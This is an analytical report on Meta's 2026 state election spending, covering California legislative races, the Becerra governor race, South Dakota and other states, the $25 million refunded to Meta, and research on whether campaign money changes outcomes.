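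Penaloza ran in Assembly District 68 against Jessie Lopez, a fellow member of the Santa Ana city council. Grow California spent more than $1.1 million against Lopez. Like Briceño, Lopez was a labor organizer who wanted to regulate AI. Firstenberg says Lopez lost by fewer than 1,000 votes, but the FPPC lists committees supporting both her and Penaloza for the November election, so she probably finished just behind him and also advanced.

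Lopez also had wealthy supporters. The FPPC lists $2.46 million from the top donors to committees formed to support her, and $1.15 million for committees formed to support Penaloza. These totals don't show which candidate had more financial support, because they leave out direct spending by committees that work in many districts, such as California Leads.

The advertising rarely mentioned technology. California Leads promoted Gonzales with testimonials from a union electrician and other working-class people, and the candidates talked about housing, education and the cost of living. Meta's committee had promoted Kelly Hancock the same way in Texas. Firstenberg thinks hiding the connection to the industry helped the candidates win. They may also have won because voters already knew and liked them, which is a reason a committee would choose them.

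Eleven of the twelve legislative candidates backed by California Leads or Grow California advanced from the primary, by Firstenberg's count. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* reports that most of the candidates the technology industry preferred fell short. The two accounts are compatible because KQED covered races up and down the ballot, including the race for governor.

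### The November results

Pulido won his seat in November. Wolffe counted at least nine business-backed Democrats who would enter the Legislature. Silicon Valley companies and investors had spent at least $50 million, much of it to help moderates beat union-backed progressives. Nearly all the candidates favored by the new technology-funded committees won.

One of them was Scott Sakakihara, a Union City councilman who won Senate District 10 in the Bay Area. Technology committees and investors spent $3.41 million supporting him in the primary, where he eliminated Anne Kepner, a consumer lawyer, and David Cohen, a San Jose councilman. Wolffe's *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026), the San Jose Inside version of her article, takes the amount from The Truth About Tech Money, a website critical of the industry. That total combines spending by several donors,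 so it does not show how much Meta contributed.

California Leads did worse with Republicans. It supported Senator Tony Strickland, Assemblymember Greg Wallis and Ed Musgrove, who was running for a Senate seat in San Diego. All three lost in a strong year for Democrats.

The committee's support could come late, as it did for Wallis. He was the only Republican in a three-way primary, so he had little to fear in June. According to filings that CalMatters (2026) compiled, California Leads had not spent money on him by May 29, though Uber's committee had already spent $165,000. California Leads may have thought a Republican incumbent was worth helping, even in a Legislature that Democrats control, because he would probably vote against new regulation. Nathan Click, a strategist for California Leads, declined to comment on the Republican losses.

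A candidate backed by technology money also lost in Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco. Jackie Elward, a progressive councilwoman from Rohnert Park with union support, beat a Democratic Marin County supervisor, even though a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires had spent nearly $4 million supporting him. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) reports that the outside money became a central issue in the race. Elward had substantial help too, with the FPPC listing $1.58 million for committees formed to support her. The super PAC was not Meta's, but the race suggests that a well-funded opponent can turn such support into a liability.

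KQED found that the technology committees won mostly by helping Democrats in safe Democratic districts. The committees still had to choose the right Democrat, but they could not lose those seats to Republicans, so their record looks better than it would have in competitive districts.

### A record year for outside spending

Outside groups had spent more than $128 million on legislative races by October 29, according to Johnson and Kimelman. That was about 73 percent more than the $74.2 million outside groups spent in 2022, the previous election without a presidential race. In 2024, they spent nearly $100 million.

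Google, Meta and other technology interests provided at least 20 percent of all contributions to the outside groups active in these races, and wholly or partly funded five of the ten highest-spending groups. Unions spent millions in response to the new committees, and casinos, landlords, insurance agents and health care companies were also active.

Wolffe's figures suggest a larger role for the industry. California Leads and Grow California together spent $41 million, which she puts at 30 percent of all independent spending on legislative races. That implies a final total of roughly $137 million, of which the $50 million from Silicon Valley companies and investors would be more than a third. One estimate covers contributions to groups and the other covers spending on races, and a group can spend some of the money it collects for legislative races on ballot measures or save it for later.

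Grow California was the larger of the two, with $24 million, and its main donors made their fortunes in cryptocurrency and venture capital. Even if Meta had paid for everything California Leads did, that would come to about 12 percent of the $137 million. META California's spending on legislators could have added at most another 12 percent.

The new Legislature convenes on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, whose victory NextGen California (2026) welcomed, will decide whether to sign its bills. The nine Democrats are too few in a Legislature of 120 members to stop a bill unless many others join them. But California lets legislators serve up to twelve years, so those who are new to the Legislature could vote on AI bills until 2038. California Leads also plans to continue. "We aren't taking our foot off the gas for 2028," Click told Wolffe by email.

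## The California governor's race

Meta also spent about $1.2 million to help elect Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who becomes governor of California in January 2027. That was more than twice what it spent on Kelly Hancock in Texas. A California governor can stop almost any bill, since the Legislature has not overridden a veto in more than forty years. Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed two AI bills that the industry opposed, could not run again because of term limits.

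### The candidates and the technology donors

Becerra had been a congressman, California's attorney general and President Biden's health secretary. He was still polling in single digits in April 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Democrat Xavier Becerra wins the top spot in November's race* (2026). That month the leading Democrat, Representative Eric Swalwell, dropped out over sexual assault allegations. Party insiders and interest groups then mostly settled on Becerra (Kuang, *It's official*, 2026). His main Democratic rivals were Tom Steyer, a billionaire climate activist and former hedge fund manager, and Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose. The leading Republican was Steve Hilton, a former Fox News host whom President Trump endorsed.

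Steyer had the most ambitious plans for the technology industry. He wanted to tax AI and spend the revenue on workers and their communities, create an AI Worker Protection Administration, and regulate data centers. According to The American Prospect (2026), a progressive magazine, he was also the only candidate who supported a wealth tax on the November ballot. The AI tax would have cost companies such as Meta money, and the wealth tax would cost California's billionaires personally.

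Mahan promised a more efficient government and opposed new taxes. Technology billionaires urged him to run, and CalMatters (2026) explained that his positions would protect them from the Legislature's efforts to regulate their industry and tax the wealthy. Becerra said much less about AI. The campaign of Steyer, a rival candidate, called Becerra's debate answer on AI and data centers a "rambling non-answer," and Becerra had still not committed to firm AI safety policies by September.

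Most of the industry's early money went to Mahan. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Roblox chief executive David Baszucki and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale each gave him the maximum of $78,400, according to Bloomberg Government's *Brin Backs Silicon Valley Mayor for California Governor* (2026). Startup investor Michael Seibel gave $1 million to a committee supporting Mahan. This was the largest gift on the February donor list from the state regulator, the FPPC (*June 2026 Primary Election*, 2026).

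Outside committees spent nearly $22 million on advertisements for Mahan, more than twice what his own campaign spent. Their strategists had told donors it would take at least $45 million to make a difference. In May, one committee returned $1 million to Netflix's Reed Hastings after it failed to raise the last $10 million to $15 million it wanted, CalMatters reported.

### How Meta paid

Meta spent $950,000 supporting Becerra on May 19, two weeks before the primary, and another $245,000 in late May. The total, $1.195 million, matches the *Times*'s October count of about $1.2 million, as reported by Anastasakos. The *Times* attributed the spending to META California, so the money probably came from that committee's $20 million. California limited direct donations to a candidate for governor to $39,200 per election, about one-thirtieth of that total.

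Meta's money seems to have gone through another committee. Meta gave the $245,000 to a pro-Becerra group that had received $1 million from Uber a week earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026). CalMatters reported Meta's first payment alongside about $1 million from Airbnb and $500,000 each from Chevron, McDonald's, the dialysis company DaVita and the oil driller California Resources.

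The recipient was almost certainly Working Families for Healthy Communities. The corporate gifts total about $5 million, and every other pro-Becerra committee in CalMatters' voter guide spent less than $2 million. Working Families spent $17.2 million, of which Meta's two payments would cover about 7 percent. The money helped pay for pro-Becerra advertising, but the donors pooled their money, so nobody can match Meta's share to particular advertisements.

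The committee's full name lists "labor and community health organizations" as its sponsors, so a voter who saw only the name would not have known that Meta, Uber and Chevron were donors.

META California also spent $478,572 supporting Becerra in its own name, according to the same voter guide. This may be in addition to the $1.2 million, which would bring Meta's total to about $1.67 million, because a gift to another committee normally appears in the recipient's spending, not the donor's. But the *Times* gave $1.2 million as the committee's spending for Becerra, so that figure may already include the direct spending.

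Meta's money may have reached the governor's race by a third route, the California Medical Association's election committee. The FPPC lists Meta as a top donor to the committee, and the association supported Becerra after Swalwell dropped out. The committee also helped candidates for the Legislature, so Meta's gift was not necessarily for the governor's race.

*The American Prospect* suggested three reasons for Meta's support of Becerra. He was the likely winner, and a company benefits when a governor owes it something. Mark Zuckerberg could also signal to other technology donors that it was time to abandon Mahan. Finally, Becerra was much better for a California billionaire than Steyer, the only other Democrat with a real chance of advancing.

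The first and third reasons fit the timing, since Meta paid when Becerra had already risen in the polls and Steyer was still a threat. The second is more speculative. Several prominent donors moved to Becerra, but mostly after Mahan had lost, when they needed no signal from Zuckerberg.

### The layoffs and Steyer's attack

On May 20, the day after the first payment, Meta began laying off about 8,000 employees, a tenth of its staff. Steyer's campaign linked the two events in a press release that day, *Meta this morning announced another round of layoffs*. Kevin Liao, a campaign spokesman, said Meta had invested in Becerra because he was "their best bet to protect their profits regardless of the human cost."

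The headline was wrong about the timing. *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed the layoffs on April 23 and scheduled them for May 20. Meta also decided to leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled. It therefore decided on the layoffs almost four weeks before it paid to support Becerra, and there is no evidence that either decision affected the other. The $950,000 came to about $119 for each person who lost a job, so Meta could not have saved many jobs by keeping the money.

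Steyer had a better argument about policy. He wanted to tax AI to help workers who lost their jobs to it, and Meta, which was supporting his opponent, gave him a prominent example. The company was cutting staff as it tried to become an "AI-first company," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026).

Steyer returned to the subject in a video after Meta's second payment. He said that corporations and special interests had spent $53 million "against me," and he included Meta's $950,000 in his list (Steyer for Governor's *NEW VIDEO*). The total appears to combine attacks on Steyer with support for Becerra. In late May, CalMatters counted $32 million in advertising against Steyer from one committee and $13 million in outside support for Becerra. It named the state's real estate agents, the California Chamber of Commerce, the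 utility PG&E and an electrical workers' union as funders of the attacks. Meta helped Steyer's opponent, but CalMatters did not name it among those funders.

Neither Becerra nor Meta seems to have answered the charge about the payments directly. Becerra's campaign instead criticized Steyer's fortune, and its *Voters Need to Know* contrasted his hedge fund with Becerra's immigrant parents, who it said had arrived in America with $12. After the primary Becerra said, "We will not be bought," possibly referring to Steyer's spending on his own campaign. When the *Times* asked Meta about its election money in October, a spokesperson commented only on the refunds.

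Steyer's campaign also attacked Becerra's record as attorney general from 2017 to 2021. It said he had been "absent, evasive, and ambivalent" about investigating technology companies, and cited a 2019 *New York Times* report on his reluctance to discuss what his office was doing. The criticism had some basis, since California was one of only two states that did not join a broad antitrust investigation of Google in September 2019.

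Becerra, whom Meta was backing, had taken the company to court twice. He had been investigating Facebook since 2018 without announcing it, and in November 2019 he asked a court to make the company hand over documents about its privacy practices. In December 2020 California joined other states in an antitrust suit against Facebook, which a judge later dismissed because the states had waited too long. California also joined the Justice Department's suit against Google that month. This record supports the complaint that Becerra was slow and secretive better than it supports the claim that he protected the industry.

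### The primary and November results

Becerra finished first in the June 2 primary and Hilton second, so both advanced. With 88 percent of the votes counted, Becerra had 27.9 percent and Hilton 24.9 percent, according to NTD's *Republican Steve Hilton Advances in California Governor's Race* (2026). Steyer was third with 21.5 percent, and Mahan, who finished sixth, had 3.9 percent in the partial count used in Kuang and Kimelman's *Follow the Money* (2026).

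Meta's money is unlikely to have decided the outcome. Becerra had already overtaken the other Democrats when Meta first paid, and a state Democratic Party poll that *The American Prospect* discussed on May 21 put him six points ahead of Steyer. A week later, he led by eight points in a Public Policy Institute of California survey, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Becerra holds strong lead in California race* (2026). He led by about six points in the partial count. Without the late advertising, voters might have started to move back toward Steyer, but the polls show no jump for Becerra.

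Meta's share of the money was also small. Outside groups had reported spending $79 million on the race by late May, and $1.2 million is about 1.5 percent of that. Even the higher estimate of Meta's total is less than 1 percent of the $213 million Steyer had spent of his own money.

Steyer's attack did not keep Becerra out of the top two, but its effect is harder to measure. Steyer rose 6.5 points, from 15 percent in the late May survey to 21.5 percent in the partial count. Becerra and Hilton each gained about five points, probably because undecided voters had to choose someone. Steyer's slightly larger gain could reflect anger about corporate donors, his huge advertising campaign, or support from former backers of Katie Porter, another progressive Democrat, whose support fell late in the race.

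Steyer's wealth also made him an awkward person to make this argument. *The American Prospect* argued that his policies suited Democratic voters but that his heavy advertising had convinced them he was "one mega-rich guy." A candidate without a fortune, such as Demi Palecek in Chicago, might have attacked Becerra over Meta's support more effectively.

KQED interpreted technology-backed candidates' poor results in the primaries as a sign of growing hostility to the industry. A simpler explanation for Mahan's defeat, which CalMatters offered before the vote, is that he was a first-term mayor who entered late and most Californians did not know him. Becerra also had money from Meta, Uber and Airbnb and finished first, so that support was not enough to make a candidate lose. However, he was not widely known as the industry's choice, and doctors, firefighters and several labor unions also backed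 him.

After the primary, the industry's donors supported Becerra. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, and Snap co-founder Evan Spiegel each gave him $39,200 on June 26. The venture capitalist Ron Conway and his family gave more than $235,000. Rich Robinson, a California political strategist, said the donors had backed Mahan and "don't want to be shut out of the Becerra administration," according to the Washington Examiner. Meta had less need to catch up. The *Times*'s October figure is almost identical to the total of Meta's two May payments, which suggests the company added little or nothing for the general election.

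Becerra easily beat Hilton in November. He had nearly 60 percent of the vote on election night, according to *Xavier Becerra elected as California's next governor, AP projects* (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the race centered on the cost of living, housing, energy and relations with the federal government. Becerra did not need Meta's help, because he was a Democrat running in California against a Trump-endorsed Republican in a strong year for Democrats.

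### Becerra's promises on AI

Becerra avoided detailed commitments on AI during the campaign. In September, Newsom called for two new safety requirements, and neither Becerra nor Hilton would commit to them, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). Becerra also made few sweeping promises on other issues and emphasized his experience.

Becerra became much more specific after he won. On November 18, Newsom's administration published an 85-page report that recommended enforceable safety standards, independent oversight of AI developers and a state power to order emergency shutdowns of dangerous models. Becerra called it "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would move quickly with the Legislature to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. He added that "the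 companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety" (Governor of California, *What they are saying*, 2026).

These promises go well beyond California's current AI safety law. Independent verification would come close to restoring the outside audits that legislators dropped from that law. If Meta spent its money to get a governor who opposed new AI rules, it had not succeeded by the end of November. The money may still have helped the company get a better hearing on the details. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that the report left the Legislature to decide who would choose and pay the verifiers. A company that could choose its own verifier would face a much weaker check.

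Becerra may soon have to decide whether to call a special legislative session on AI. On December 1, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that state agencies could prepare for AI laws he expected within months. He wanted legislators to consider the bills in a special session so that the laws could take effect immediately. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported that Becerra was more likely than Newsom to call the session, and that Becerra's spokesman did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

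## Spending in other states and the $25 million returned to Meta

By the end of March 2026, Meta's committees outside California had spent only about $2 million of their $45 million, nearly all of it in Texas and Illinois. The Tech Oversight Project's list of states with AI money in their elections also includes Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Ohio and South Dakota. A campaign filing shows that a Meta committee was active in South Dakota, but the money that can be identified in the other four states came from other donors.

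### South Dakota

Forge the Future Project, Meta's Republican committee, reported spending $521,000 on digital ads and mailers for 17 candidates before the June 2 legislative primaries, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Legislative primaries attract millions in spending as Republican factions fight for control* (2026). The article did not connect the committee to Meta. Forge the Future was not listed as a state or federal PAC, so information about its donors was hard to find.

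The money still almost certainly came from Meta. The IRS record that ProPublica publishes for a committee of that name lists Meta as a related organization. The South Dakota group's website also states two of Meta's usual aims, favorable rules for AI and parental oversight of what children do online. Forge the Future had about $1.39 million left at the end of March, more than enough to pay for the South Dakota campaign. The committee had to add "with Meta" to its name in Texas, but a South Dakotan who received one of its mailers would have had to find the IRS record to learn of the link to Meta.

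The committee spent an average of about $31,000 per candidate, slightly more than the $27,000 it averaged for its Texas House candidates. But a South Dakota legislative district has only about 25,000 residents, so the money came to roughly $1.20 per resident, compared with 14 cents in Texas. Searchlight counted at least $2 million in spending by 23 groups on the legislative primaries, and only one of the groups it described had spent more than Forge the Future.

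Republicans dominate the South Dakota Legislature, and the primaries were a contest between two factions of the party. In 2024, voters had ousted 14 Republican legislators, many of whom had supported a bill to regulate a carbon dioxide pipeline that other Republicans wanted to stop. The winners replaced the party's legislative leaders and banned the use of eminent domain for such pipelines. The factions then fought over state aid to business and over incentives and regulations for data centers. Ten of the ousted legislators ran again in 2026, and business leaders helped pay for the campaign to return the legislators' faction to power.

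Meta had an obvious interest in the business faction, but the article does not name the 17 candidates, so it is unclear whether the committee backed that side or how many of the candidates won. The business faction had mixed results. Senator Lauren Nelson beat Jean Hunhoff, one of the ousted legislators, 53 percent to 47 percent, while Senator John Carley, who helped run the Freedom Caucus's PAC, narrowly lost to William Meirose, as Rifaat (2026) reported for South Dakota News Watch.

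Technology money outside the $65 million also reached the same primaries. A federal PAC affiliated with NetChoice, a trade association that advocates for data centers and has Meta as a member, gave $150,000 to a committee run by Paul TenHaken, the mayor of Sioux Falls.

### Alabama, Florida, Georgia and Ohio

The Tech Oversight Project counted $20 million in spending on state races and attributed most of it to Meta and Google. Jenkins, who reported the figure, did not break it down by state or donor. Meta's known spending on candidates in Texas, Illinois and South Dakota comes to about $2.4 million. Most of the rest was probably in California, where Meta and Google jointly funded California Leads.

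In Florida, the identifiable money is from Leading the Future, which pledged $5 million to support Representative Byron Donalds for governor. The network also endorsed Republican candidates for the Florida and Georgia legislatures. According to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, the network supported these legislative candidates through issue ads by Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors or report the ads to state election agencies.

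AI-focused PACs also spent $2.4 million on four U.S. House races in Georgia, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Georgia*. The money came from two committees that don't belong to Meta: Leading the Future's Republican committee, which spent $1.9 million, and one that favors AI regulation, which spent $500,000.

Meta has a clearer stake in Alabama, where it is backing a data center in Montgomery. State regulators approved a 1,400-acre solar project to support the center, the second of its kind. The Alabama Reflector called data centers a major statewide issue that divided the two main candidates for governor. But the biggest spender in the state's May primaries was a sports betting committee funded by DraftKings and FanDuel, which put in more than $9.3 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, FanDuel Amass Pro-Gambling Wins in Alabama Primary* (2026).

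Meta also has a data center in New Albany, Ohio. On August 31, Build American AI announced an advertising campaign in Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The announcement came two weeks after Jenkins's article, so the Ohio money in the Tech Oversight Project's count must have come from something else.

The public trackers could easily have missed any spending by Meta in these four states. Tech Influence Watch's Georgia page covers federal races, and Transformer's *About This Tracker* lists the Federal Election Commission as its source of campaign finance data. The anonymous tracker adds state filings only from Texas and Illinois. It put Meta's spending at $1.9 million through June 22. It also listed META California and the umbrella committee as "dormant," although Meta had spent about $1.2 million supporting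 Xavier Becerra in California the month before.

### The refunds and what remained

On October 16, 2026, the *Times* reported that American Technology Excellence Project had refunded $22 million to Meta in two payments, one in July and one in August. META California had returned $3 million in August. Anastasakos writes that a Meta spokesperson called the refunds part of "adjustments" and declined to answer further questions.

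The umbrella committee gave back 49 percent of its money and the California committee 15 percent. Together they kept $40 million of the $65 million. The table compares that amount with the spending that filings and published reports attribute to Meta's committees.

| | Umbrella and partisan committees | META California | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgeted and transferred by Meta | $45 million | $20 million | $65 million |
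| Refunded to Meta | $22 million | $3 million | $25 million |
| Kept by the committees | $23 million | $17 million | $40 million |
| Spending traced | $2.6 million | $1.8–2.3 million | $4.4–4.9 million |
| Spent elsewhere or still unspent | $20.4 million | $14.7–15.2 million | $35.1–35.6 million |

The $2.6 million is the spending the two partisan committees reported to the IRS through March 31, plus the South Dakota campaign. It may count a little money twice if Forge the Future paid for some of its South Dakota advertising before April. The California figure includes the $1.2 million for Becerra and the $602,000 for Proposition 1, the housing bond. The upper end adds META California's direct spending on Becerra, in case that was separate.

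Only about an eighth of the $40 million can therefore be matched to a race or ballot measure. The real total is higher, perhaps much higher, because the California figure omits everything META California spent on legislative candidates, and the figure for the other states omits nearly everything after March, including any advertising for the general election. The committees also had to pay consultants and staff. Their year-end reports to the IRS, due at the end of January 2027, should show what they spent in the last months of the campaign.

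The Tech Oversight Project counted roughly $20 million of AI money in all state races by mid-August. If that total includes everything Meta's committees had spent, they had more than $40 million left before the refunds, and Meta took back somewhat over half of it. This is a rough estimate because the count may be incomplete. *AI Super PACs* (2026), the library of advertisements the project built alongside the count, warns that it cannot catalog every digital advertisement, and digital advertising was a large part of what Meta's committees bought.

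### Why Meta took the money back

Meta did not need the cash, and as the only donor to both committees, it could get the money back without negotiating with anyone. The company has not explained why the money was returned, so the possible reasons have to be judged by how well they fit the timing and the amounts.

Poor primary results may have contributed, but Meta had spent only about $826,000, or 1.3 percent of its budget, on its losing candidates in Texas and Illinois. After the Illinois losses in March, it also spent money in South Dakota and on Becerra before asking for any back. Meta may have decided to avoid Democratic primaries after Illinois, but that would not explain why it took back so much money it could have spent on Republicans. The November losses of Republicans backed by AI super PACs, covered in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026),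 came too late to have affected the decision.

Public anger over data centers fits the timing better. In June, WYSU (2026), a public radio station in Ohio, carried a report that Americans were increasingly uncomfortable with what AI could do to jobs, energy bills and society. By late August, Axios wrote that the backlash against data centers was "becoming a defining issue of the midterms." Opponents had already used Meta's support against Adam Braun in Chicago and against Becerra. Growing anger could make such attacks more damaging to the candidates Meta wanted to help.

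But other supporters of AI responded to the same anger by spending more. Build American AI had about $50 million on hand when it announced its campaign in Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin, and it planned to expand as legislatures prepared bills for 2027. It advertises in support of data centers and AI infrastructure, whereas Meta's committees promoted candidates, mostly without mentioning AI. Meta could have switched to that kind of advertising if it was worried about embarrassing its allies, but there is no sign that it moved the refunded money there.

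Meta may also have shifted its attention to Washington. In July, the month of the first refund, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would partly preempt state AI laws. Mark Zuckerberg has grown closer to President Trump. In September, he and other technology executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," a voluntary pact in which companies agreed to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding." *The Washington Post* reported in October that Meta had given $5 million toward Trump's new White House ballroom.

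Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Zuckerberg signed the accord after the refunds, and the White House had already named Meta as a ballroom donor in October 2025, only a month after Meta funded the umbrella committee. Meta's federal lobbying spending fell slightly in the first half of 2026. Even if the FRONTIER Act had passed, Meta would have needed allies in statehouses on data centers and chatbots. Better relations with the White House may have made the state campaign seem less urgent, but there is no evidence that Meta moved the $25 million into federal politics.

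The simplest explanation is that Meta had budgeted more than its committees could use. At the South Dakota average of $31,000 per candidate, $45 million would support nearly 1,500 candidates. Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow are known to have helped 33. Most of those whose names are known were incumbents or had strong support from others, so they did not need much help.

Meta could have spent its whole budget on state races if it had been willing to attack opponents or saturate a few districts with advertising, though it had promised, at least in Illinois, to keep its campaigning positive. The sports betting companies spent more than $2.2 million attacking one Alabama Senate candidate, Rusty Glover, in a district of fewer than 150,000 people, or more than $14 per resident, according to Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026).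 In California, outside groups spent $9.2 million on a single Assembly district before the primary.

The timing and size of each refund fit this explanation. Only a handful of states still had primaries after August, which left the umbrella committee with a large sum and few good places to spend it. META California returned a much smaller share of its money, and it had more use for the money in the fall because some November races in the state were between two Democrats.

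A surplus does not explain why Meta wanted the money back before the election. The committees could have saved it for 2028, when California Leads plans to continue its work. Meta may have preferred to keep the cash for other purposes, or it may have become less sure about continuing to pay for state campaigns under its own name. OpenAI's Greg Brockman also changed his mind about political spending that fall and dropped a second $25 million gift to Leading the Future, Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC*.

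## Whether the spending changed election results

Meta's money probably did not decide the California governor's race or any of the Texas and Illinois races whose margins are known. Most of the candidates it helped won or lost by wide margins, and other groups often spent more on them than Meta did. The most likely exceptions are a few races for the California Legislature, where Meta was one of several large donors.

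The table lists money spent on races, which is far less than the $65 million Meta budgeted. The last row covers California Leads, Meta's joint committee with Google, which is not part of the $65 million.

| Race | Party | Money spent | Candidates backed | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas comptroller and Legislature | Republican | $1.23 million | 12 | 11 in the primary, 8 in November |
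| Illinois House | Democratic | $561,000 by March 13 | 4 | 1 in the primary |
| South Dakota Legislature | Republican | $521,000 | 17 | Unknown |
| California governor | Democratic | $1.2 million | 1 | 1 |
| California Legislature (California Leads) | Mostly Democratic | $17 million | No separate count | Nearly all the Democrats; three Republicans lost |

### Two ways to score a committee

A committee's success rate depends on whether one counts candidates or dollars. In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow backed four candidates and one of them, Paul Kendrick, won, a success rate of 25 percent. Measured by dollars, the rate was 41 percent, because the committee spent $230,000 of its $561,000 on Kendrick, more than it spent on any of the three losers.

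Forge the Future's candidates won 11 of 12 primaries in Texas, or 92 percent, but only about 60 percent of its money went to winners. Kelly Hancock, the one candidate who lost, had received nearly 40 percent, according to Texas Scorecard. The Texas committee's success rate was almost four times the Illinois committee's when measured by candidates, but only about one and a half times when measured by dollars.

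The amount spent is a better guide to where a committee tried hardest, but one expensive race can dominate the total. The day after the November election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive congressional races with a known winner. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million. More than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single Senate seat in Ohio.

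### Why a win rate does not measure effect

The effect of spending is the difference between the actual result and the result without it, and a count of wins doesn't measure that. Meta backed eight Texas House Republicans who sought another term, and all eight won renomination. But about 97 percent of all Texas House Republicans who sought another term won renomination, so a committee that picked eight of them at random and spent nothing could have expected 7.8 to win.

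Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, said it had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races in 2026 (about 92 percent). White (2026) reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing campaigns.

The same pattern appears in the primaries. White's *Election results* examines crypto and AI spending on the primaries for 88 congressional seats. The committees got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of the money was spent on the winning side, because they spent more per race in the contests they lost.

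When several groups support the same candidate, no one can tell from the result whose money made a difference. The sports betting companies backed three of the four Illinois candidates Meta supported, and Meta paid for only about 7 percent of the spending by the main committee supporting Xavier Becerra.

A loss is also hard to interpret. Committees sometimes spend the most on candidates who are in trouble, as Meta did with Hancock, so a candidate who lost may still have gained votes from the spending. Comparing spending with results will therefore overstate the effect of money spent on favorites and understate it for underdogs.

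### What research finds about political advertising

The economist Steven Levitt addressed this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994) by studying elections from 1972 to 1990 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' talent and the district's politics change little between contests, so a change in spending more plausibly explains a change in the vote. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's share of the vote by about a third of a percentage point at most.

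Field experiments give stronger evidence. A campaign randomly chooses which voters receive its mail, calls or visits, and researchers later ask contacted and uncontacted voters how they voted or plan to vote. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 such experiments and added nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people chose in a general election was zero. Another mailer does not change most voters' minds because they already know which party they prefer.

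Voters in a primary can't use party labels to choose between candidates, because all the candidates belong to the same party. Kalla and Broockman found signs that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measure contests. This means Meta spent much of its money in the kind of election where advertising is most likely to work, and in races where many voters would not have known the candidates.

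Advertising also seems to matter more for lesser-known offices. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018 in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022). They compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where similar voters saw different numbers of advertisements. The effects were much larger in races for offices such as governor, attorney general and state treasurer than in presidential races, and came mainly from changing people's minds rather than getting more supporters to vote.

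Even a large effect may not last. In early 2006, Texas governor Rick Perry let researchers decide at random when and where his reelection campaign would run about $2 million of television and radio advertising. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and colleagues reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the heaviest advertising raised his support by about five percentage points, but almost all of the gain disappeared within a week or two. Meta's committees advertised in Texas and Illinois in the last few weeks before the primaries, so any effect had less time to fade before the vote.

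Forge the Future's choice of digital advertisements, mail and phone calls in Texas was less promising. In *Do Online Advertisements Increase Political Candidates' Name Recognition or Favorability?* (2014), Broockman and Donald Green worked with two legislative candidates who showed a week of heavy Facebook advertising to randomly chosen groups of voters. In some cases the voters remembered the advertisements, but they were no more likely to recognize the candidate's name or view the candidate favorably. The study covered only two campaigns, and digital advertising has changed since then.

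The study closest to Meta's situation is *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), by Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams, which covers state legislative elections. Before *Citizens United*, roughly half the states banned or restricted independent spending by corporations. The study compared those states with the rest, before and after the ruling, and found that Republican candidates for state House seats became about four percentage points more likely to win in the states that had to drop their bans. That is a substantial change, but it reflects everything the ruling newly allowed corporations and unions to do in those states, so it doesn't show what one company can achieve by backing a dozen incumbents.

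These findings suggest that Meta's money could have changed the result of a close race but not a lopsided one. In the Texas and Illinois races where Meta spent money, every known margin was at least 11 points. Becerra's primary was closer, but Meta supplied only a tiny share of the outside money in that race.

The strongest case that the spending changed a result is Mark Pulido's primary for the California Assembly, where outside groups spent about fifteen times the $600,000 that Wolffe reports for Pulido's own campaign. Pulido was a little-known city councilman, so that much advertising may well have put him in the top two. But California Leads paid for only a small part of it, so he might have advanced without Meta's money.

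### Access to the winners

Spending on a candidate who would have won anyway makes more sense if the donor wants access. Michael Beckel of Issue One said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that this kind of spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write a bill. A company that wants access can benefit without changing the election result, as long as the winner remembers its help.

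Experimental evidence indicates that money helps people get meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with an activist group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. The prospective attendees had all donated to campaigns, but the group mentioned this in only a random selection of its requests. When it did, members of Congress and their senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often.

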